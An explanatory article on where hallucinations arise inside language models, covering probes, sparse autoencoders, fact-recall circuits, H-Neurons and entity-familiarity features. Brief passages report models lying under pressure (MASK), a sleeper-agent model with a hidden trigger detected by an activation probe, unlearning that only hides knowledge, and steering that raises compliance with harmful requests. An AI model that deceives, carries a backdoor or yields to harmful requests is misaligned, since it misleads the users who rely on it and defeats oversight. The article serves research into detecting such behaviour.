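# Where hallucinated answers come from inside language models, and how far a model's account of itself can be trusted

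## Hallucination, self-report and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They sometimes give false answers confidently, which researchers call hallucination. When a user asks how they arrived at an answer, they give an explanation that may not describe what happened. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, so they can check its answers and explanations against those computations instead of relying on more text from the same model.

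In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59. It correctly answered 95 and explained that it had carried the one, but the researchers' trace of its computation showed a different method. Both exchanges raise the question of whether a model's words reflect what it knows and how it computes.

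Strong models still often invented facts in early 2026. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30 per cent of cases, and the same model without search in about 60 per cent. Newer models have come out since.

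### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported and that the model gives as if it knew it. The first two parts of this definition are standard. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe text that reads well but is inaccurate or lacks support from external evidence. The third part, confidence, is less settled. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines hallucination as a confidently incorrect response and treats expressed uncertainty as a separate category.

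The labelling rules of the *HalluScore* (2026) benchmark illustrate the third part. A hesitant wrong answer counts as an error rather than a hallucination, since the model did not present it as fact. "I don't know" is not a hallucination either. But a false claim that opens with "many people believe" does count as one, presumably because the phrase attributes the claim to other people without expressing any doubt.

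Many published hallucination rates do not account for all this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that the usual evaluation checks whether a response is accurate but does not distinguish confident mistakes from hedged ones. Rates from two papers may therefore count different things.

Some false answers are given to questions that have a correct answer. In one of Alansari and Luqman's examples, a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. The real capital, Riyadh, is named often in the kind of text that models learn from, so it is unclear why the model did not give it. In another of their examples, the question has no answer. Asked who first travelled to Mars, a model replies "Sarah Collins in 2022". The right response was abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information. The question of Kalai's birthday is an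 intermediate case, because it has an answer that the model may never have learned.

An answer can also contradict text that the user has supplied. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains only one. The model mishandled its input, so knowing more facts would not have helped. Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can also depend on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked about his home, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, even though it is true of the real world.

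(Researchers often sort these cases into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, but the labels shift. For Kalai and colleagues an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality; for Alansari and Luqman it adds something that the source does not contain, which may even be correct.)

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* divides false answers into "semantic illusions", which at least one rewording of the question corrects, and "confabulations", which no rewording corrects. A semantic illusion suggests that the right answer was already available to the model. When the paper re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two models, confabulations were harder to detect and reduce than semantic illusions.

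Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how developers train them. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model learns little from a birthday that appears only once in that text. Their analysis implies that the hallucination rate on such facts, before further training, should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers for at least 20 per cent of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. The analysis predicts how often models will err, whatever their architecture, but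 not where inside a network a particular false answer arises.

### Why a hallucination is not a lie

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition of lying from philosophy: the speaker believes the statement to be false and intends the hearer to accept it as true. Someone who states a falsehood they believe is only inaccurate. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) cites a stricter rule, under which an answer is a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses two probabilities to distinguish hallucination from lying. It measures hallucination as the probability of a wrong answer when the model simply answers the question, and lying as the probability of a wrong answer when the model has an instruction or incentive to mislead.

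Whether a program has beliefs is disputed, so Ren and colleagues test for consistency instead. They ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms and treat a stable answer as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that favours a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement, and compare what it says with that belief. None of the models they charted was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), which is good evidence that the two are different properties. But because the researchers infer belief from answers, when a model gives the same false answer every time, they cannot tell whether it represented the truth internally but failed to output it.

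### Self-reports

A self-report is anything a model says about its own knowledge, confidence, reasoning or internal state. The self-reports that matter most here are about what the model knows ("I have no information about this person"), how sure it is ("I am 90 per cent certain") and how it reached an answer ("I carried the one").

Some of a model's claims about itself are easier to check than others. An outsider can test a claim to know something by asking the question, and can test stated confidence, the certainty a model expresses in words or numbers, by counting how often answers given at 90 per cent confidence are right. A claim about method is harder to check, because many procedures give 95 for 36+59, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. A correct self-report also doesn't show that the model drew on its own internal state. A model could accurately report that it is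 unreliable on obscure birthdays just because its training text contains articles about language models.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current chatbots use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers.

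The attention sublayer moves information between token positions. It has several attention heads working in parallel, each of which computes how much weight a position should give to the others and copies information accordingly. The other sublayer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that MLPs often retrieve facts.

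Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes an update and adds the update on. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and, leaving aside a rescaling step, a layer changes it like this:

new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers can break that sum down and measure how much each component contributed.

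After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 points above another's is about 7.4 times as likely. The model selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities are an imperfect guide to truth because they apply to words. For example, "Riyadh" may get a low probability only because "The" would also be a natural way to begin the answer.

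### Probes, and how to score them

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from them, such as whether a question has an answer. To build that probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, some with answers and some without, and saves the residual stream vector at a chosen layer and position for each one. The researcher then fits a formula that predicts from the vector whether the question has an answer. The simplest probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the vector by a learned weight and add up the results.

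If a probe succeeds on new questions, that suggests the information is present at that point in the network. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A complex probe can also find patterns in noise, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and report how far the real result exceeds that baseline. Even if the information is there, later layers may never use it. And if the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe cannot read.

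Papers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one gives six pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking and does not set the threshold for an alarm. If hallucinations are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

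A detector can have a very high AUROC without explaining the behaviour it detects. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. The researchers took the average difference in activations between pairs of prompts, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" That one direction detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. This may be enough for a safety alarm, but it does not explain how the trigger works.

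### Features and attribution graphs

A probe can detect only what its designer chose to look for. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular hypothesis, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and store them along overlapping directions.

Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these directions without labels. Each is a small, separate network that expands an activation vector into a much longer list, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero entries. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total size of the entries, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. Each entry corresponds to a feature, a direction in the activations that ideally responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers name a feature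 by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the name is an interpretation. The method also has known faults. Features can duplicate or absorb one another, and a second training run may yield a different set.

An attribution graph shows how features work together on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute containing 30 million features, then traced how those features influenced one another and the output. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path to "Austin".

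The substitute model only approximates the real one, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't show why an attention head attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they publish are successes. They treat each graph as a source of hypotheses about the model.

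### Information present and information used

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see how the output changes. Ablation removes an internal component, for example by setting a feature to zero, while steering strengthens or adds one. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

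Lindsey and colleagues tested their Dallas graph in this way on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap showed that the answer depended on the model's representation of the state, whereas a probe that detected "Texas" would have shown only that this representation was present somewhere in the activations.

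Amnesic probing can turn a probe into a causal test. Researchers subtract the component along the probe's direction from the activations, then let the model continue. If its performance drops, the removed information probably mattered, although the subtraction may have damaged something else.

Interventions can also mislead because researchers sometimes have to push a feature far beyond its normal strength to get an effect, and the model may then not work as it ordinarily does. An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the ablated part doesn't matter, because networks often carry the same information along several routes, and another route can take over when a researcher blocks one.

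## How a transformer recalls a fact and how a false one takes its place

### Recalling one fact

To complete the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", a transformer has to treat two name tokens as one person, retrieve what it learned about him in training, and select his sport from among those attributes. Researchers have traced roughly where in the network each step happens.

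The work starts at the last token of the name, "Jordan". Attention heads in the early layers copy information about "Michael" to this position, so the residual stream there represents both names. An MLP can then respond to the combination. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which a single MLP combines the names and also adds the fact. The simplest way to do the combining would be a neuron that computes

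activation = max(0, michael + jordan − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan but 0 for Michael Phelps. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. If that vector points in the model's direction for basketball, the stream now contains the fact.

The "Jordan" position never receives the words "plays the sport of", because each position in these models takes in information only from earlier ones. The MLPs in the early and middle layers therefore add many of Jordan's attributes to that position, such as his team and nationality, whatever the question is. At the end of the prompt, attention heads in later layers read from the "Jordan" position and copy over the requested attribute, which raises the logit of "basketball".

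This account comes largely from two papers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer produced the answer, then restored internal states one at a time from a run without noise. Restoring middle-layer MLP outputs at the subject's last token was the most effective way to recover the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced the attributes from there to the attention heads that extract them.

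Real models spread a fact over many neurons, which once seemed to make recall impossible to read neuron by neuron. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer it at that level in *Fact Finding*, and later researchers cite their work as evidence of how widely a fact is spread. Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, gave a more hopeful answer in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in response to two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those asking who wrote the fourth Gospel.

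Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They conclude that models recall facts through several paths, each of which a researcher can read, because the neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The Dallas graph had a similar structure, with one route to "Austin" through "Texas" and another more direct one. Because there can be several routes to a fact, a model that stops giving the fact may still know it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous material, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

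Researchers still disagree about how readable neurons are in general. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a computation can be described as sparsely in MLP neurons as in sparse-autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the company Goodfire, also found that neurons have concise descriptions. But Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that an earlier Goodfire essay on the same theme was too loose in what it counted as a neuron with a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

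### Too little knowledge, or the wrong attribute

Recall can fail because the MLPs add too little information about the subject, or because the attention heads select the wrong attribute. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), Yu, Cao and colleagues looked for both failures in three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. They took about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is" from the ParaRel dataset, keeping only those with one right answer.

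Yu and colleagues read the models' intermediate steps with the logit lens, which converts the output of a component partway through the network into token scores as if it came from the last layer. They applied it to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token and counted the right answer as retrieved if it ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary at any layer. The right answer met this threshold for the vast majority of questions that the models answered correctly.

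They then sorted the wrong answers by the same test. If the right answer never reached the top 1 per cent, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, because the MLPs had not enriched the subject with enough knowledge. If the right answer did reach the top 1 per cent, they called the error an extraction hallucination.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Share of errors: enrichment | Share of errors: extraction |
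|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

These figures suggest that the answer was available inside Llama-2 for more than three quarters of its errors, though that share is probably too high. The top 1 per cent of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and if a question asks for a country, an MLP that promotes country names in general could put the right one among them. The models also could not abstain, because Yu and colleagues took the most probable capitalised token as the answer. In a chatbot, some of these errors might have been "I don't know" instead.

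Sorting the errors could not establish that the two components cause them, so Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment on the model. They added random noise to the subject's tokens and kept the cases in which this made the right answer more probable than the model's original false one. They then exchanged the output of one component at a time between the normal and noisy runs to measure how much each contributed to the false answer. The largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for enrichment errors, and from upper-layer attention just before the answer for extraction errors. This is better evidence for two separate causes than the percentages are, although a noisy run could be included even if another wrong answer was more probable than the right one.

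The two kinds of error also differ in ways that don't depend on the logit lens. Under the same random noise, the false answer persisted in 86 per cent of attempts for enrichment errors and 45 per cent for extraction errors. This resembles the difference between confabulations, which persist however the question is reworded, and semantic illusions, which some rewordings correct. In extraction errors, the subject also tended to be more strongly associated with the false answer than with the true one. That would fit the answer from the model that named Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, though nobody has traced that answer.

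In Yu and colleagues' results, models were on average more certain when they made enrichment errors than when they made extraction errors, although the paper states the opposite. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged 4.54 for enrichment errors and 4.76 for extraction errors. A user therefore can't rely on low confidence to reveal that a model lacks the knowledge.

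As a final test, they fine-tuned each model to promote the right answer in its MLPs and to favour it over the false one in its attention heads. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Llama-2 then correctly answered reworded versions of 47.6 per cent of the questions it had previously failed, compared with 41.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5 per cent of the answers it had got right before, compared with 82.3 per cent. However, the training had included the right answers to the failed questions, so although the method corrects known errors, the test doesn't show that it would make a model invent fewer facts about new subjects.

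Later researchers have mostly kept the idea that false answers have more than one internal source, but have looked for those sources in units smaller than a whole MLP or attention sublayer.

### Concepts that the input does not contain

Recall starts from the model's representation of its input, and that representation can contain things that are not in the input. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Noise to Narrative*, first with CLIP, a transformer that processes images. They gave it 1.3 million images of random noise and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. Then they searched 50,000 ordinary images for those that most activated each resulting feature.

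The autoencoder had learned its features from noise alone, yet for many of them, the 16 images that activated the feature most strongly had closely related subjects. Fewer features passed a stricter test, in which adding the feature's direction to the residual stream had to change CLIP's label for all 32 unrelated images in a batch to the feature's concept. The noise had activated directions that the model uses to represent real things.

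In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues cut images into patches and text into short runs of tokens, then shuffled the pieces. The smaller the pieces, the more features became active, in both CLIP and the small language model Pythia-160m. The increase was largest in the middle layers. Scrambled text activates more concepts even though it conveys less, seemingly because the models represent more interpretations when the input doesn't clearly support one.

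Another possible explanation is that the autoencoders in this second experiment needed more features just to reconstruct scrambled input, which was unfamiliar to them too because they were trained on ordinary images and text. The noise experiment avoids this problem because its autoencoders were trained on noise, but it covered only images.

To connect features to false output, Suresh and colleagues asked Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, to summarise long texts. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the text) to 1 (complete hallucination). The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict the score from the features active in the prompt. They report that these features reliably predicted hallucination, so some of the risk could be detected before Gemma began writing.

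The features predicted the errors but may not have caused them. A text's difficulty may both activate particular features and lead to errors in the summary. The task also tested whether Gemma stayed faithful to a text it was given, which is different from recalling a fact from training. A model could understand the question about Kalai's birthday and still have no date to retrieve.

### Why training produces guesses

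Missing knowledge alone does not explain why a model gives a date at all. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang offer a statistical explanation, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. Their bound for facts that appear once in training uses an old method for estimating how much a sample leaves out.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. The chance that the next statement is about someone new is therefore also about 20 per cent. For someone new, the model can only guess, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

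The full bound subtracts three corrections from this share:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/(number of possible wrong answers) − sampling error − calibration gap

A birthday question has 364 possible wrong answers, so the first correction is only about half a percentage point. It would matter much more for a yes-or-no question, which has just one. The sampling error shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text.

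The last correction matters most. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a false birthday, but the gap between its probabilities and those of its training text is so large that the bound permits an error rate of zero. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero because it rewards a model for matching the text. The bound therefore makes hallucination hard to avoid for a model that only imitates its training data, but doesn't make hallucination unavoidable for a chatbot with further training.

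The bound also assumes that the questions resemble the training examples. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the actual error rate can be higher. The bound also sets no useful minimum for facts that appear many times in the training text, such as the capital of Saudi Arabia. Errors on those facts need another explanation, and a plausible one is that the model fails to extract the right attribute.

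After pretraining, developers usually choose between models by their scores on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. For example, two models may each have learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite its 36 hallucinations.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and abstention scores zero, then a guess with probability p of being right scores on average

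p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right, p, is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9 points, more than 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state this threshold in their instructions, so that a model can be graded on whether it abstains at the right times.

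The scoring argument is about incentives, and it predicts behaviour only to the extent that training and selection follow these benchmarks. It also assumes that a model has some usable estimate of p. The network itself determines whether the model has one and whether its default tendency to decline takes effect.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, claim to have found a very small part of the network associated with hallucination. They sampled several answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and sorted the answers into true and false. For each MLP neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to its layer's whole output while the model generated the answer. They then trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The neurons left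 with positive weights, which contributed more to false answers, are the H-Neurons.

In six models, the classifier needed between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000. It identified false answers to TriviaQA questions with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, depending on the model, while classifiers built on the same number of random neurons reached 56 to 68 per cent. Without retraining, it reached 66 to 76 per cent on biomedical questions. It also worked on most models for questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where its accuracy was 43 per cent, below the 51 per cent from random neurons.

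Those few random neurons gave an accuracy of 81 per cent for Mistral-7B on the invented questions, so information about hallucination must be spread widely through the model.

To find out what the H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 and ran the models on four benchmarks. These contained questions with false premises (such as ones about the feathers of cats), misleading information, challenges to the model's correct answers, and harmful requests. Amplifying the H-Neurons generally made the models accept more false premises, follow more misleading text, abandon more correct answers and comply with more harmful requests. Suppressing them generally had the opposite effect.

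Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents a birthday for much the same reason it gives in to a user who insists on a mistake. Compliance rose more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones, and in some cases it dipped at intermediate strengths. The researchers suggest that strong amplification may push a model outside its normal activation range, which also makes the results at those strengths harder to interpret.

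They also found that the same neurons could be used to detect hallucinations in the base models, before any training to follow instructions. They present this as support for Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucination starts in pretraining. The finding is consistent with that view, but it doesn't test the bound, which would hold however many neurons carried the signal.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues checked whether the neurons were as special as they seemed. They repeated the search with Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They generated ten answers to each question and kept only the questions the model always got right or always got wrong, which made the labels cleaner but left out the uncertain cases.

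Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result. Their classifiers used two to nine neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions for Gemma, but only 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of open-domain web questions. They say the first two results exceed the original ones, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, which is on a different scale.

The choice of neurons was less reliable. The penalty that makes the classifier sparse adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. If two neurons carry the same information, a weight of 1 on either adds the same penalty as a weight of 0.5 on both, so the classifier can arbitrarily keep one and drop the other. Of the 22 H-Neurons selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When the researchers switched to a penalty that spreads weight over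 similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

Cavus and colleagues then compared the neurons selected on each dataset, which Gao and colleagues had not done. The TriviaQA and biomedical selections shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce among about 348,000. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and the biomedical questions and NQ-Open shared none. Yet a classifier trained on one dataset worked to some degree on the others, and the one trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the biomedical questions. The simplest explanation is that many neurons carry overlapping information about hallucination and each search picks out a few of them.

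Other behaviours may have a more definite location. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons that work together across millions of prompts, and found a small group that was both necessary and sufficient for a common linguistic behaviour. But many prompts remained unexplained, possibly because some computations don't depend on a small number of neurons. The evidence so far suggests that hallucination is closer to those computations.

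The causal claim is harder to judge. When Cavus and colleagues switched off Gemma's H-Neurons, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent. If these neurons simply caused false answers, we would expect accuracy to rise. Doubling their strength also lowered accuracy slightly in both models. For Gemma, the control with random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2 per cent, so more than half of the drop from switching off the H-Neurons may not have been specific to them.

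But accuracy is a poor measure of hallucination here, because the researchers counted explicit refusals as wrong answers. A model that replaced some lucky guesses with "I don't know" would have lost points even as it hallucinated less. The researchers also did not repeat the four compliance benchmarks, so the evidence linking these neurons to over-compliance still comes from Gao and colleagues' own experiments.

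## Recognising a name and knowing the answer

A model can recognise a name from its training without having learned any reliable facts about the person, and it can learn someone's nationality and profession without learning their birthday. If a user asks for the birthday, whether the model declines or invents an answer depends partly on whether its internal signals respond to the name being familiar, to the model having learned some facts about the person, or to it having learned the birthday.

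Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools and other entities. To separate familiarity from factual knowledge, they credited a model with recognising an entity only if it stated a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the question. A fluent biography of the wrong person did not count. By this standard, only about one model in eight recognised the average gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

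### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models for features that respond to whether the model has facts about a name. From Wikidata, a free database of structured facts, they took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

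These labels describe whether the model has some facts about an entity, which is more than familiarity but doesn't guarantee that it has any particular fact. The model might get a "known" player's birthplace and team right but the birthdate wrong. The researchers accept that some labels are mistaken, since a model can guess an attribute correctly or have facts about an entity that the dataset didn't test.

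To find the features, they ran publicly released sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name. They gave every feature a separation score:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find features that detect unknown entities. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that worked only for films could not rank first. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

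The best "unknown" feature in that model activates on "20 Angry Men", on an invented Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best "known" feature activates on the real versions. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known feature wrongly activated on only 6 per cent of the titles, but the unknown feature activated on just 53 per cent, so it missed nearly half of them.

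Across ordinary web text, the correlation between the features' activity and the probability of the token was below 0.07 in all three models tested. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the features respond to predictable tokens in a name, such as "Men" after "12 Angry".

### Steering towards abstention and invention

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown feature made it decline almost every time, for all four types of entity. It also made the model decline questions it could answer. Asked where LeBron James was born, Gemma normally says Akron, Ohio. Under steering, it said that it could not provide real-time information such as birthplaces. (A birthplace is not real-time information, so the reason it gave was false as well.)

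The known feature had the opposite effect in some cases. Gemma normally declines to say when the invented player Wilson Brown was born, but when this feature was strengthened, it said he was a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. But on average, the known feature reduced abstention only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known feature did not reduce abstention at all. There is therefore much stronger evidence that these features can make a model decline to answer than that they can make it invent an answer.

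In another test, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown feature's direction, and the model declined to answer far less often. The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

The features also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract attributes, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown feature lowered their attention even to known names, and steering with the known feature raised it. To check whether any large disturbance would do the same, the researchers compared each feature with ten random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the known feature had a larger effect than all ten, and the unknown feature had a larger effect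 than nine. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown feature had a larger effect than only one, although the second-ranked one had a larger effect than nine.

The two features that the researchers used for steering in Gemma 2 2B are in layers 13 and 15, before the two extraction heads they highlight. These features can therefore respond to how much information the earlier MLPs have added about the name, but not to whether those heads later extract the requested attribute.

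Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked separately for features that predict wrong answers. They excluded questions the model declined to answer and read the residual stream just before each answer began. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, the best feature was more active before wrong answers and predicted them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Of their features, this one bears most directly on whether the model has the fact the user wants, but it predicts errors only moderately well.

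### Do models use these features at normal strength?

The researchers steered the model very strongly, adding vectors about twice as long as the residual stream itself. They illustrate the effect with Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma. Without steering, Gemma answers that he was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declines to answer, at 500 it calls him a professional soccer player, and at 800 its answer begins with stray characters.

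Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B with the same two features. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering with the unknown feature produces abstention. They then tested the features at the values they take on ordinary questions. For each question about an unknown entity, they found a matching question about a known one, ran the model on the known entity and set the feature to the value it had for the unknown entity. If the feature were enough to produce abstention, the model should now decline about as often as it does for unknown entities. They express the result as a fraction:

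installation strength = rise in abstention after the change ÷ normal difference in abstention between unknown and known entities

Suppose a model declines 60 per cent of questions about unknown entities and 10 per cent of those about known ones. If changing the feature raises the rate for known entities to 15 per cent, the change has reproduced 5 of the 50 percentage points between them, a strength of 0.1. Che and Li found that for both published features, the change reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. A direction for refusing instructions had a clear effect at natural values, so the method can detect such effects.

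Gemma was also less accurate when asked about entities under rare aliases. Setting the known-entity feature to its value for the common name did not restore the accuracy. This feature alone is therefore not enough to give the model access to the facts it can recall under the common name.

Che and Li then tried a broader representation, the average difference between the model's activations on known and unknown entities. Adding this direction to Llama 3.1 8B strongly affected whether the model declined to answer, but removing it had only a weak effect. In Gemma, removing the direction had more effect than adding it. Llama may have other mechanisms that compensate when the direction is removed, while in Gemma the direction may work only in combination with other signals.

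The published features may still contribute to abstention. Ferrando and colleagues reduced abstention by removing the unknown direction from the weights, though that change affected every token and layer, not just the feature's value at the name. The features detect known and unknown names well, and researchers can use them to control the model, but they seem to play only a small part in its ordinary decisions.

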